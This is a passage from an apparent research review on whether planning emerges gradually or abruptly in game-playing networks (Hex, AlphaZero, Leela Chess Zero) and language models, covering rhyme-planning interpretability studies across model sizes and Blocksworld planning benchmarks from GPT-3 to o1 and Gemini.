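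A rating also averages over whole games, so it can hide abrupt changes on particular positions. Suppose one kind of trap decides 5% of an agent's games against an opponent that is otherwise its equal. Until the agent learns the trap, it loses all of those games and scores 47.5% overall. If it then suddenly masters the trap, its score rises to 50%, a gain of 17 Elo points. The Hex trend gives the same gain for about 8% more compute. Random and perfect play on a 9-by-9 board are about 2,000 points apart, so the smooth rise Jones found could include more than a hundred sudden improvements of this size.

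A network's average loss can also improve while the network gets worse on some positions. Neumann and Gros (2024), in *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law*, found that ratings in Checkers and the seed-sowing game Oware rose steadily with network size and then abruptly began to fall. The largest Oware network's average loss in predicting the winner improved throughout training, but its loss on opening positions improved at first, then stalled and got worse. Oware games tend to end on nearly empty boards, so the same late positions come up very often. Neumann and Gros think that large networks learn these positions at the expense of openings, which matter more for winning.

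Neumann and Gros also used Connect Four to test the theory, described earlier, that networks learn many small skills in order of how often each is useful. If every position were a separate skill, a network should have a low loss on positions more common than some cutoff and a high loss on the rest. Instead, the loss rose smoothly as positions became rarer. They suggest that positions are not independent skills. But these losses are averages, which would also rise smoothly if the network had learned each position either fully or not at all, and had learned a smaller share of the rarer ones.

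### Tactics learned beneath a smooth rating

In *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance*, Lovering, Forde and colleagues (2022) tested 21 checkpoints of one of Jones's best Hex agents on particular positions. The positions covered nine patterns that human players learn. The simplest is the bridge, in which two pieces of the same colour have two empty cells between them, and filling either cell would connect them. If the opponent takes one cell, the player has to take the other. For patterns like this, the researchers built boards on which the agent would lose unless it replied correctly.

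The agent's results on these tests improved about halfway through training. The full system, with its search program, began to pass before the network could pass alone. One would expect this order if the search finds the right replies and the network then learns them from it. It also means that one can't tell from a rise in the rating when the network itself learned a tactic, because the search may already have been finding the right move.

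For the bridge, the agent acquired the ability about 60% of the way through training. But the correct move had begun to stand out from the other moves earlier, so part of what the agent needed was developing before it passed the tests.

The "halfway" and "60%" figures may be misleading, because Jones saved checkpoints at exponentially increasing amounts of compute. If the figures refer to positions in the list of 21 checkpoints, the agent had used much less than half of its compute by the middle one. For example, if the last checkpoint took 10,000 times as much compute as the first, the middle one would have taken 1% of the total.

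The tests are also weak evidence about planning. Completing a bridge prevents a later loss, but a network could learn to do it as a local habit of playing in one of the two cells when the opponent plays in the other. Lovering and colleagues also point out that on every board with a forced reply, the agent has to interrupt a chain that is about to win. The patterns may therefore have improved together because the agent learned one general defensive response.

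### Chess concepts during training

McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, followed many more concepts through a training run of a million steps. At successive checkpoints, they trained probes on each of the network's 20 main layers to predict features of a chess position, including material (the value of the pieces on the board), mobility, king safety, forks and pins. They took many of the features from the scoring function of Stockfish 8, a conventional chess engine, and added 116 of their own.

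The labels for the Sokoban probes changed along with the agent's behaviour. McGrath and colleagues avoided this problem by testing every checkpoint on the same positions from human games, with labels that depended only on the board, so any rise in probe accuracy had to come from a change in the network.

Many concepts became readable at about the same point early in training, when the network's choice of moves was also changing quickly. A second training run developed in much the same way. The researchers also tried to use sets of these concepts to predict the network's estimate of who would win. Material was the main predictor early in training, and king safety and mobility became important only relatively late.

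This is evidence of a fast change in what the network represents, but concepts that appear together were not necessarily learned separately. Forks, pins and mobility all depend on which squares each piece can reach, so a simple probe might be able to detect all three once the network represents those squares clearly.

The concepts all describe the current position, not moves the network expected to make later. A fork or a pin is an arrangement of pieces, and mobility is how freely the pieces can move. A network could represent all of these without looking ahead, so the early burst does not show when look-ahead began. McGrath and colleagues also note that their probes show only correlation.

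### How a future move affects the present one

The best evidence of look-ahead in chess comes from Leela Chess Zero. Jenner and colleagues studied only the network that proposes Leela's moves, without its search program. The network is a transformer with 15 layers and 109 million parameters. A similar network has reached ratings above 2600 on the chess site Lichess without search.

As described earlier, replacing the activation for only the landing square of the move two turns ahead made the network much less likely to choose the right move now. Jenner and colleagues also traced how information about that future move reaches the present decision. The network handles each square much as a language model handles a token, so its attention weights show which squares exchange information. One attention head in the twelfth layer often carries information from the future move's landing square to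 the present move's landing square.

They tested this path by setting one of the network's roughly 1.5 million attention weights to zero. In more than 10% of puzzles, this lowered the log odds of the correct move by over 1.5, enough to reduce a 50% probability to 18%. Setting the other 4,095 weights in the same attention head to zero had a much smaller effect.

Other heads follow the movements of particular pieces. A knight head, for example, mostly connects squares a knight's move apart. If the future move was a knight move, the researchers stopped the knight heads from carrying information out of its landing square, except back to the square the knight had come from. The network could still represent the move but had less access to its consequences. Blocking the heads that matched the moving piece lowered the log odds of the correct move by at least 1.5 in 60% of the puzzles tested. Blocking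 heads for other pieces had little effect. This suggests that Leela uses the future move partly by working out what it would achieve.

Jenner and colleagues measured these effects on only 22,500 of 900,000 puzzles (2.5%), choosing those that Leela solved and a much weaker network did not, and in which the opponent's reply was fairly obvious. In 83% of the chosen puzzles, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, usually because the player has sacrificed a piece there. The effects were generally weaker in the other 17%, where zeroing that single attention weight did less damage than zeroing the other 4,095. The results show that Leela looks ahead in some difficult positions, but not how often it does so in ordinary play. The researchers also followed only one line of play and did not work out the full algorithm.

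### Further ahead, and along a second line

Cruz applied the same methods to longer puzzles and found signs of look-ahead as far as the seventh move, counting the present move and the opponent's replies. Probes predicted the fifth move less accurately than the third, and for the seventh they did only slightly better than on a network with random weights. This decline with depth is gradual, unlike the abrupt failures on star graphs.

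In some puzzles, the head that carries information back from the third move also carries it back from the fifth and seventh. Cruz takes this as a sign that Leela uses similar mechanisms at different distances. If so, look-ahead at several depths could have appeared together when those mechanisms formed. But Leela also relies on different heads in different situations. For instance, the head in the twelfth layer matters most when the line ends in checkmate, and another head matters more when it doesn't. If these heads formed at different times, look-ahead averaged over many positions would have grown gradually, even if each head formed quickly.

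To test whether Leela considers more than one line, Cruz found 609 puzzles in which it favoured two first moves, each leading to a different continuation. Disrupting the landing square of the third move in one line often made Leela more likely to choose the first move of the other. This would be expected if the network compares the two lines, which would be closer to planning than following only one. The evidence is weaker than for a single line because the effects are smaller and each group Cruz analysed had only 36 to 111 puzzles. Cruz says the experiments can't settle whether Leela is planning or has learned sophisticated pattern matching.

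### How the look-ahead arose

Jenner et al. and Cruz studied a network that had finished training, so their results don't show how its look-ahead developed. Their nearest substitute for an earlier checkpoint is the copy with random weights, which resembles a network before training. Jenner et al.'s probe was far less accurate on that copy than on the trained network, but two measurements can't show whether accuracy rose gradually or suddenly.

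Their results don't show how look-ahead changes with model size either. Jenner and colleagues used a weaker network, with only 390,000 parameters, to choose puzzles. They kept puzzles that it failed and didn't test it for internal look-ahead, so it might still look ahead in easier positions.

Running the same tests on earlier checkpoints of Leela would help, but the choice of puzzles could distort the result. The finished network solves all of them, while an early checkpoint would probably fail many. On the puzzles it fails, the early checkpoint might still be looking ahead along a wrong line, which a probe trained to find the correct line would miss. Probe accuracy could then rise during training because the network was getting better at chess, even if it had been looking ahead all along.

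## Latent planning inside language models of different sizes

Language models come in families of several sizes, so researchers can give every member of a family the same test and look for the size at which planning appears. Much of this work follows Lindsey and colleagues' study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, which found that the model represented "rabbit" before it wrote the line ending in that word. The study can't show how planning develops with training or model size, because it examined one finished model whose size Anthropic has not published. Maar and colleagues also point out that outsiders can't reproduce the result, because the model is closed.

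Later researchers drew the two conditions described earlier from work by Lindsey and colleagues. These are forward planning, where a representation causes a later word, and backward planning, where it also shapes the words before that one. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed "rabbit", the model ended the line with "habit" (forward planning) and changed the middle from "was like a starving" to "was a powerful" (backward planning).

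A model can pass the forward part without planning its line. Suppose it writes most of the second line without regard to rhyme, and only at the last word uses the first line to choose a rhyme for "grab it". Changing its internal representation of the first line would still change the last word. Only evidence of backward planning rules this out, and some researchers have tested for it much more strictly than others.

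### Knowing the noun but missing the article

The most detailed comparison of sizes is Hanna and Ameisen's study of Qwen-3, in which a model has to write "an" because the next word will be "accountant". They used transcoders to find the components responsible. Each layer of a transformer contains a block called an MLP, whose activations are hard to interpret because each number in them tends to respond to many unrelated things. A transcoder is a second network that learns to reproduce the MLP's output from a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero on any given input. Each of these numbers is called a feature, and ideally responds to a single concept. In the 14-billion-parameter model, a feature for "accountant" strengthens features that promote "an".

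The test had 458 descriptions of people and things, of which 353 call for "a" and 105 for "an". A model that always wrote "a" would be right 77% of the time, so Hanna and Ameisen reported recall for each article separately. Recall of "an" is the share of the 105 cases in which "an" is the model's top choice. As described earlier, this score was zero in the two smallest models and passed 80% only in the largest.

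The smaller models could usually work out the intended noun, since they generally produced it more than 60% of the time when the researchers supplied the correct article. The pattern is clearer in a second task, where the models continue the text "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there". The next word should be "is", because one dog remains, but the small models wrote "are". Given "are", they still produced the right number, as in "there are 1 dog", so they could do the subtraction but didn't use the result in time to choose the verb.

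On this task the 4-billion-parameter model scored just below chance on "is", and the 8-billion-parameter model was always right. In a Spanish version, where the model chooses between "el" and "la", recall of "la" improved with size but never exceeded 60%. So planning in Qwen-3 seems to appear at 8 billion parameters for verbs, at 14 billion for English articles, and beyond the range tested for Spanish articles.

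Planning ability also depends on how developers train a model after pretraining. At 1.7 billion parameters and above, base models, which have had only pretraining, were somewhat better at "an" than instruction-tuned models of the same size, but only the instruction-tuned models became good at "is". Hanna and Ameisen suggest that articles resemble pretraining text more closely, while instruction tuning involves a lot of mathematics. They expect models to learn to plan bit by bit, starting with the tasks that matter most for the loss. Average performance could then rise smoothly even if it combines many separate steps, as with the quanta described earlier.

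### What boosting a feature can rescue

Recall of "an" counts only top choices, so it can turn steady growth into a jump, as with the nine imaginary models. A fuller toy calculation allows for the fact that English uses "a" more often than "an", which makes a model with no information about the coming noun lean towards "a". Call this pull *b*, measured in log odds, and let *s* be the push towards "an" that comes from the planned noun. If the model puts all its probability on the two articles,

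probability of "an" = 1 / (1 + exp(*b* − *s*))

and "an" is the top choice only when *s* is greater than *b*. Suppose *b* is 2, the average *s* rises in even steps across five models, and *s* varies from sentence to sentence with a standard deviation of 0.5.

| Average push *s* | Probability of "an" in a typical sentence | Recall of "an" |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 18% | 0.1% |
| 1.0 | 27% | 2% |
| 1.5 | 38% | 16% |
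| 2.0 | 50% | 50% |
| 2.5 | 62% | 84% |

These figures are invented, but the recall column looks much like the Qwen-3 results. The two smallest models score roughly zero and the largest scores above 80%, although the push grows by the same amount each time.

Multiplying the planning features by five, as described earlier, corrected failures at 4 and 8 billion parameters, which shows that something like this push was present in models that scored badly. Multiplying randomly chosen features did not help. Setting the planning features to zero lowered the probability of "an" in cases where a model had succeeded.

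The rescue doesn't show that the mechanism was nearly finished, though. In the toy model, a fivefold boost would rescue any sentence in which *s* is above 0.4, only a fifth of the value needed. Boosting an inactive feature does nothing, so it would usually not help the 0.6- and 1.7-billion-parameter models, which seldom had any planning features active. The 14-billion-parameter model had many active whether it succeeded or failed, so its remaining failures must have another cause. Hanna and Ameisen mention weak connections from the noun to the article as a possible fault in immature circuits, but they tested only whether the noun features were active.

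The planning features for "accountant" promote "an" largely through intermediate features, such as those for saying "a" or "an", rather than directly. When the researchers boosted the planning features but held all the other features fixed, most of the benefit disappeared. The effect is also fairly specialised. Boosting the same noun features in the middle of a children's story often made a model produce the noun, but seldom with "a" or "an" in front of it.

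An experiment in Chinese gives a causal measure that doesn't depend on the models' scores. Chinese puts a measure word between a number and a noun, as in the English "two *head* of cattle". Hanna and Ameisen replaced the planned noun's features with those for a different noun and checked whether the measure word changed to match. The success rate generally rose with model size, from about 20% to 52%. This looks like gradual strengthening, though the experiment used only ten sentences.

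### Qwen-3 models rhyme late in the line

An article comes immediately before its noun, so choosing it takes very little foresight. Couplets are harder, and Qwen-3 handles them differently from Claude 3.5 Haiku. Hanna and Ameisen had each model complete 985 couplets from their first lines. The 14-billion-parameter model rhymed about 60% of the time, or 80% if matching vowels counted as a rhyme.

The model's features usually show little sign of a plan at the start of the second line. As the line nears its end, features for "near the end of a line of poetry" become active and lead the model to attend back to the end of the first line, where it picks up the sound to rhyme with. When the researchers boosted these features early in a line, the larger models rhymed more than two words too soon. When the researchers suppressed the features, the larger models rhymed less than 20% of the time on couplets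 they had originally rhymed correctly.

To test forward planning, the researchers suppressed the rhyme features at the end of the first line and boosted those for a different sound. The 8- and 14-billion-parameter models then produced the new rhyme about 40% of the time. The words in the middle of the second line also changed more than random variation would explain.

But the new words did not help the models reach the new rhyme. The researchers removed the last word from both the altered and the original lines, then had the models complete them while still steering the models towards the new sound. If the models had written the altered lines to lead up to that rhyme, they should have produced it more often after those lines. They produced it about equally often after both kinds of line. The two largest models did slightly better after the altered lines, which Hanna and Ameisen treat as only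 a hint of backward planning.

They found a short-range version in a small minority of couplets. For example, a feature for "night" was sometimes active before the model wrote "in the night", so it could have helped to choose "in the". When they activated such features in story fragments, the models wrote the target word in coherent text adapted to fit it about 10% of the time at best. Larger models adapted the text more often.

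Hanna and Ameisen think backward planning comes late because it is hard to learn and training does little to encourage it. A model has to learn separately how each kind of plan should affect the words before it. Teacher forcing also supplies the right article ("a" or "an") during training, even when the model would have chosen the wrong one. They suggest that reinforcement learning might encourage planning more, because the model then has to continue from its own mistakes.

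### One model that uses the line break

Haiku's plan was visible at the line break, before the second line began. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) checked that position in fourteen open models with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters: six sizes of Qwen3, four of Gemma-3 and four of Llama-3.

The researchers first trained probes to predict the second line's rhyming word from the activations at the line break, using 1,000 couplets for training and 200 for testing. For comparison, they trained the same kind of probe on the first token of the second line. If a model prepares its rhyme at the line break, the line-break probe should do better. In Gemma-3, the line-break probe's largest accuracy advantage at any layer rose from 0.11 at 1 billion parameters to 0.38 at 27 billion. In the other two families, the advantage was indistinguishable from zero up to 8 billion parameters and clearly positive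 in the largest model.

On this evidence, information about the rhyme builds up at the line break as models grow. But this could happen simply because the line break attends to the word before it, even if no later computation uses the information. Ma and Rui tested whether models use it with activation patching. They ran a model on a line ending in "fright" and on the same line ending in "fear", and copied the internal state at one position from the second run into the first. If the model then rhymed with "fear", it was using the information at that position.

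The table gives the percentage of completions that switched to the new rhyme when they copied all layers at once.

| Model | Copying the first line's last word | Copying the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 1 | 7 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 15 | 2 |
| Qwen3-4B | 42 | 7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 53 | 2 |
| Qwen3-14B | 63 | 7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 76 | 1 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 37 | 1 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 78 | 0 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90 | 0 |
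| Gemma-3-27B | 85 | 67 |
| Llama-3-1B | 59 | 2 |
| Llama-3-3B | 87 | 0 |
| Llama-3-8B | 79 | 0 |
| Llama-3-70B | 75 | 2 |

The values in the last-word column rise smoothly in Qwen3, but this is weak evidence of planning, because a model that chooses a rhyme only at the end of the line would also respond to a changed last word. Only Gemma-3-27B has a high value in the line-break column. It uses the information at the line break, and the other models don't seem to, including a Llama model more than twice its size.

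When Ma and Rui copied activations one layer at a time in Gemma-3-27B, copying at the line break had its largest effect at layer 33, where 63% of completions switched. Around layer 30, copying the last word stopped working well and copying the line break began to work, as if the information had moved from one position to the other. These figures come from only five pairs of prompts, with 20 completions each. At layer 33, the rate for individual pairs ranged from 40% to 90%, and the 95% confidence interval for the average runs from 48% to 78%. A second experiment used far more prompts and pushed the activations towards a new rhyme instead of replacing them. At the line break, this succeeded 85% to 95% of the time across layers 30 to 40 of Gemma-3-27B, and almost never in Qwen3-32B or Llama-3.1-70B. The difference between the models is therefore better supported than the 63% figure.

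The jump from 0% to 67% between the 12- and 27-billion-parameter Gemma models is among the sharpest changes seen with model size. Compounding can't explain it, because the test doesn't require a long series of correct steps. But counting rhymes can miss small probabilities. With no switches in 100 completions, the true rate could be as high as about 4%. In log odds, that upper limit is −3.2, and 67% is +0.7. If the influence of the line break had grown from log odds of −9 at 1 billion parameters to −4 at 12 billion, the table could look the same. Recording the probability of each rhyme, instead of counting completions, would show whether it was already rising in the smaller models.

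Ma and Rui traced the effect to attention heads that carry information from the last word to the line break. They ranked the heads by how strongly they attend from the line break to the last word. Copying the outputs of the top one, two or three heads had almost no effect, but copying the top five switched the rhyme in 46% of completions. A stricter test of the same five heads reached 57%, close to the 63% from replacing the whole state at the line break.

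One possible reason is that the heads left unchanged still carried the original rhyme and outweighed the others. If these heads had formed one after another during training, the line break might also have had little effect until most of them were in place. In that case, a few gradual changes would have produced a sharp onset. But removing or overwriting heads in a finished model does not necessarily follow the order in which they formed.

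### Where the plan is, and whether there is one

A model that shows no effect at the line break may still be planning, because it could plan from the last word directly. Maar and colleagues found that even Gemma-3-27B has this second route. It still rhymed and prepared for its rhymes well when they blocked its attention to the line break alone or to the last word alone, but its performance collapsed when they blocked both.

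Their results also count against a simple size threshold. By intervening at the line break, they could change the rhyme in Gemma-2-9B, an older and smaller model than the Gemma-3-12B in which Ma and Rui found no such effect. So two Gemma models move rhyme information to the line break, and size alone doesn't predict which ones.

Maar and colleagues tested 23 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters and report signs of planning in all of them. Their method, which needs no transcoders, averages a model's activations over 85 lines ending in one rhyme sound, does the same for another sound, and subtracts the first average from the second. Adding the difference to the activations at a single token steered the model towards the second sound. Without steering, Gemma-2-9B followed a first line ending in "wing" with "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When steered towards "-ight", it wrote "Soaring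 above bathed in a golden light".

To look for backward planning, they removed the first line and the last word of the second, then had the model fill in the missing word. Without the first line, the model could infer the rhyme only from the wording of the second. All 23 models produced the right sound more often than chance. When the second line had been written under steering, they produced the new sound about as often as they produced the original sound for ordinary lines. Larger models and instruction-tuned models generally did better.

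This seems to conflict with Hanna and Ameisen, who found little backward planning in Qwen-3, a family that both groups tested. Much of the difference probably comes from whether the model had access to the first line. In Hanna and Ameisen's test it did, so it could often find a rhyme whatever the rest of the second line contained, and the wording of that line could add little. Removing the first line makes a weak effect of the wording detectable. It also lets a two-word preparation such as "in the" before "night" count as evidence of planning, even if nothing earlier in the line depended on the rhyme.

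Topic may also confound the removal test. First lines that end in "night" or "light" may lead to second lines about darkness and stars, where the topic alone makes "bright" a likely last word. Maar and colleagues used how often the other rhyme sounds turned up as their chance level, which would not correct for this. Steering doesn't fully avoid the problem either, because the average of many lines about night may include the topic as well as the sound.

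Their question-answering test does not use rhyme. They took questions with answers such as "an eye" and steered the model towards "heart" before it began to answer. In all 23 models, this made "an" less frequent and "a" more frequent. This result can also be reconciled with the Qwen-3 results, in which the smallest models always chose "a", because the test measures changes in how often each article appears and so can detect an effect too weak to make "an" the usual choice. In the toy calculation above, a rise in the probability of "an" from 18% to 27% would leave recall near zero.

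Steering a model towards a whole rhyme family worked well, but steering it towards one particular word within a family did not. When Maar and colleagues tried to make a line end in "light" instead of "night", or the reverse, they could change the word's probability by at most 20% in Gemma-2-9B and 50% in Gemma-3-27B. They suggest that planning for a specific word may emerge only in larger models, and that the method might work better on a model like Haiku. A 1-billion-parameter model could therefore plan for a rhyme family and still be far from choosing a specific word, such as "rabbit", in advance.

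### Preparing for later tokens in ordinary text

Before researchers turned to rhymes, Wu, Morris and Levine (2024) studied more generally whether language models prepare for later tokens, in *Do language models plan ahead for future tokens?*. During training, the loss on a later token also adjusts the computation at earlier positions, because the later position draws on them. Training could therefore teach the model to compute something at one position purely because it will be useful further on, which they call pre-caching. Their alternative hypothesis, breadcrumbs, is that the model computes only what helps with the next token, and some of this happens to help with later tokens too.

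To separate the two, they trained models "myopically", blocking the signal that runs from the loss on a later token back to earlier positions. This training doesn't reward pre-caching, so if a myopic model performs about as well as a normal one, pre-caching can't matter much. They found little sign of pre-caching on natural language in GPT-2, a small model, but its importance grew with model size and became appreciable in larger models.

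This was early evidence that preparation for the future increases with scale, but it reveals little about how abruptly that happens. The measure also averages over ordinary text, where most tokens don't depend on a distant goal. A model could plan its rhymes well and show hardly any benefit on this measure, just as a sudden improvement on rare tokens barely changes the training loss.

*Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) revisited the question with Gemma 2, examining which features probes relied on to predict tokens up to five places beyond the next one. Features that looked pre-cached contributed less than features that were directly useful for the next token, which the paper takes as strong evidence for breadcrumbs. Ma and Rui's results on ordinary text are consistent with this. Their probes' accuracy fell with distance, and by eight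 tokens ahead they did no better than a baseline based only on word frequency. The probes did far better on couplets, where the rhyme was also about eight tokens away.

How far ahead a model computes depends on what the text requires. Gemma 2 can therefore look mostly myopic on ordinary text and still prepare rhymes, as Maar and colleagues found in its 9-billion-parameter version. Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Planning in Language Models*, showed this dependence in small transformers of one design, trained from scratch on different tasks. They compressed the model's activations into a limited set of codes and measured how much the prompt's codes revealed about the model's state when it produced each later token. This measure, mutual information, is zero when knowing one quantity reveals nothing about the other.

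On an artificial grammar, where each token depends mostly on those nearby, the information fell to about a fifth of its initial value within ten tokens. A larger model, with 0.3 billion parameters, showed the same rapid drop. On a path-finding task, the information stayed high for later steps, and on short paths it was higher for the second intermediate node than for the first. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues think the model may be working backwards from the goal, as the successful networks on star graphs seem to do.

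They also looked for signs that the models represent alternatives. Each graph had two correct paths and a decoy, and the researchers considered only cases that the model solved. On short paths, the activations at the prompt held 7.6 times as much information about the unchosen correct path as about the decoy. On longer paths, the ratio fell to 1.45 and the model's accuracy fell from 92% to 60%. A second version, trained to predict several tokens at once, had a ratio of 1.82 and an accuracy of 85% on the longer paths. The representation of alternatives thus seems to weaken as the task gets harder and to strengthen as the model gets better at it.

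Mutual information, like a probe, shows only that information is present. A network that had computed which nodes connect to the goal would hold information about both correct paths, even if it never compared them.

### Why the estimates run from 1 billion parameters to more than 70 billion

Someone who wanted to know the size at which language models begin to plan could take very different answers from these studies.

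| What counts as planning | Where it appears |
|---|---|
| Steering changes a later rhyme, and the words before it fit the new rhyme better than chance | Every model tested, from 1 billion parameters |
| Training makes the model prepare information that only later tokens need | Little in GPT-2, more in larger models |
| The coming noun decides the article | Partly at 4 and 8 billion in Qwen-3, reliably at 14 billion |
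| A change of rhyme makes the model write a line that suits it, with the first line still visible | Not clearly in Qwen-3 up to 14 billion |
| The rhyme can be changed from the line break alone | Gemma-2-9B and Gemma-3-27B, but not Llama-3.1-70B |

The measurements behind these answers mostly agree. For example, Ma and Rui's results at the line break match those of Maar and colleagues for the models both groups tested. The answers differ because the definitions of planning require different things.

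Some definitions of planning exclude each other's best examples. When a model represents "accountant" in order to choose "an", the representation is useful for the next token. Hanna and Ameisen count this as planning, but it wouldn't be pre-caching, which requires information that is useful only later. A model could thus become excellent at choosing articles and verbs without any increase in pre-caching. Conversely, a model could pre-cache a fact about the distant end of a sentence without affecting any of the words in between, which would not be backward planning.

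Hanna and Ameisen also showed that a definition of planning based on probes alone can be misleading. Dong and colleagues had reported that probes could predict features of a response before a model wrote it, such as which animal would appear in the next sentence of a story. Hanna and Ameisen got similar probe results with one of the same models, Llama-3-8B. They then copied the activations from the end of one prompt into another whose story had a different animal. In every model they tested, the animal changed to match the copied activations less than 10% of the time. These models met the probe-based definition of planning, but most did not meet a causal one. The continuations also didn't prepare for the animal, since they used words such as "small" and "curious" that would suit a fox or almost anything else.

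Whether planning grows smoothly or appears suddenly with size also depends on which of these standards researchers use. Probe accuracy, the effect of boosting a feature and the ability to restore a rhyme all tend to improve gradually, while recall of "is" and control from the line break jump from one model size to the next. Even within one model family, one measure can jump while others grow smoothly, as Gemma-3's probe and patching results show.

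### What a few sizes can show

Each family contains only four to six sizes, with wide gaps between them. Consecutive Qwen-3 models in Hanna and Ameisen's study differ by a factor of 1.75 to 2.8, and the two largest Gemma-3 models differ by a factor of 2.25. Llama-3 has no model between 8 and 70 billion parameters. As with GPT-3, gaps like these can make a gradual rise look like a jump.

Models within a family also differ in more than size. Developers may train a larger model on more text, train a smaller one to imitate a larger one (distillation), or fine-tune each differently. The effects of instruction tuning on "is" and "an" show that such differences can move an apparent threshold without changing the number of parameters. Families differ from one another in further ways, such as tokenization. Gemma treats the comma and the line break at the end of a line as two tokens, while Qwen and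 Llama merge them into one. A separate token might make it easier to store a rhyme at the line break, but it isn't sufficient, because the smaller Gemma-3 models have it too and don't use it that way.

Gemma-3-27B might use the line break because of its size, or because its particular pretraining run happened to produce that solution. Each released model comes from a single pretraining run, and in smaller networks the same architecture and data can give very different results from different seeds. Maar and colleagues saw the effect in both the base and instruction-tuned versions, which indicates that the mechanism formed during pretraining. This is not an independent replication, because the instruction-tuned version was trained from the base model.

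Hanna and Ameisen, Ma and Rui, and Maar and colleagues all compared finished models. Their results show that some small models have parts of a planning mechanism, but not when a larger model acquired those parts during its own training. Researchers could investigate this using open families such as Pythia and OLMo, whose developers publish checkpoints. Transcoders would take a lot of compute, because researchers would probably have to train new ones for every checkpoint. Maar and colleagues' steering test takes much less compute and already gives a signal at 1 billion parameters, so researchers could use it to track a single small model throughout its training.

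## Planning written out in text: benchmarks and reinforcement learning

A model that writes out its reasoning can use its own text as memory. In the star graph drawn earlier, a model that has written "8 connects to 1" needs only one more lookup to reach 5. A model planning latently has to do both lookups in one pass through its layers. Xu and colleagues' models solved much deeper graphs when they wrote out their steps. Written planning can therefore improve a great deal even if the model looks no further ahead internally.

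A jump between successive releases could also have several causes. GPT-4 and GPT-5 differ in training data, training method and how much text they write before answering. They probably also differ in size, but OpenAI has not published the size of either.

### Blocksworld from GPT-3 to o1

Planning researchers have used Blocksworld, a puzzle about rearranging stacks of blocks, for decades. *PlanBench* (Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues, 2022) turned it and a parcel-delivery puzzle into a benchmark for language models. In one problem, the red block is on the blue one, the yellow block is on the orange one, and the goal is to put orange on red. Four actions are enough: take yellow off orange, put it down, pick up orange and stack it on red. GPT-4 wrote a six-action plan that also took red off blue. The extra actions were unnecessary but legal, so the plan counted as correct. A single illegal action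 would have made the plan fail, so the score is all-or-nothing, like *p*^*L*.

PlanBench also has disguised versions of the same problems. Mystery Blocksworld replaces the names of actions and relations with misleading words, and another version uses random strings. The renaming doesn't affect a conventional planner, a search program that treats every name as an arbitrary label.

The early results were poor. *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2023) tested models on 600 problems with three to five blocks. With one solved example in the prompt, GPT-3 solved 1% of them and GPT-4 solved 34%. Having GPT-4 write down the state of the blocks before and after each action raised its score only to 36%. On Mystery Blocksworld, the same technique raised GPT-4's score from 4% to 9%.

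In September 2024, OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini, its first models trained to reason at length before answering. Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati tested them within about a week in *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (2024). The table gives scores on the 600 problems when the prompt included no solved example.

| Model | Ordinary names | Misleading names |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1.3% | 0% |
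| GPT-4 | 35% | 0.2% |
| GPT-4o | 35.5% | 0% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 59.3% | 0% |
| LLaMA 3.1 405B | 62.6% | 0.8% |
| o1-mini | 56.6% | 19.1% |
| o1-preview | 97.8% | 52.8% |

Scores on problems with ordinary names had been rising for some time before o1-preview, while scores on problems with misleading names had hardly moved. The same two releases therefore look like a continuation of the trend with ordinary names, but a sudden jump with misleading ones. When the names were random strings, o1-preview still solved 37.3% of the problems.

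On 110 larger problems, with 6 to 20 blocks and shortest solutions of 20 to 40 steps, o1-preview solved only 23.6%. Each step must have become less reliable on these problems, perhaps because there were more blocks to keep track of. If the success rate per step had stayed the same, compounding errors would have caused a smaller fall. The model had solved 97.8% of the original problems, which needed between 2 and 16 steps. Even if all of them had needed only two, its success rate per step would have been 0.989, enough to complete 64% of forty-step plans. Valmeekam and colleagues also suspected that OpenAI had limited how much reasoning the model could write, since the amount levelled off as the problems got longer.

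They also gave o1-preview 100 Blocksworld problems that had no solution. It recognised 27 of them as impossible and wrote a full plan for 54. An exhaustive search would have found that no plan existed.

### Plans of several hundred steps

In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) used much harder problems. They generated 45 new tasks in each of eight puzzle domains, including Blocksworld tasks with up to 477 blocks. The models could not use tools, and a validation program checked every plan. In the disguised version, random strings replaced all the names.

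| Model | Solved with ordinary names (of 360) | Solved with disguised names |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 142 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |

The best of three conventional planners solved 234 tasks with 30 minutes per task. Several of the language models' plans had more than 200 steps, and one from GPT-5 had 1,729.

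All-or-nothing scoring accounts for some of the apparent leap from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5. If all the tasks were equally long and errors were independent, going from 20 solved tasks to 205 would require about a fivefold reduction in the loss per step. That is a large improvement between two releases, but it doesn't require a new kind of computation. The estimate is rough because the tasks vary greatly in length and difficulty.

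Researchers disagree about what the disguised tasks show. *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models* (2026) argues that the drops in score confirm that recent progress comes from world knowledge, not symbolic search. That explanation fits GPT-4.1, which solved no tasks once the names changed, but it fits Gemini 3.1 Pro poorly, because that model still solved 231 tasks without meaningful names.

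Recognising the disguised puzzles doesn't seem to explain how well Gemini 3.1 Pro coped with the disguise. In its written reasoning, the model often identified four of the domains from their structure, for instance by noticing that a game about pushing things around a grid was Sokoban. Its total fell from 104 to 97 in those four domains and from 141 to 134 in the four that it never identified.

A model's score may also drop because it has trouble applying unfamiliar rules, even if it plans as well as before. Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026), in *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, renamed the symbols in Blocksworld step by step, which leaves every solution the same length. The share of valid plans from the language model they tested fell from 67.5% with the original names to 40% with all of them replaced. The extra failures were malformed actions and actions that the rules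 did not allow at that point, which the model could have produced because the renamed rules were unfamiliar.

### Scale or training

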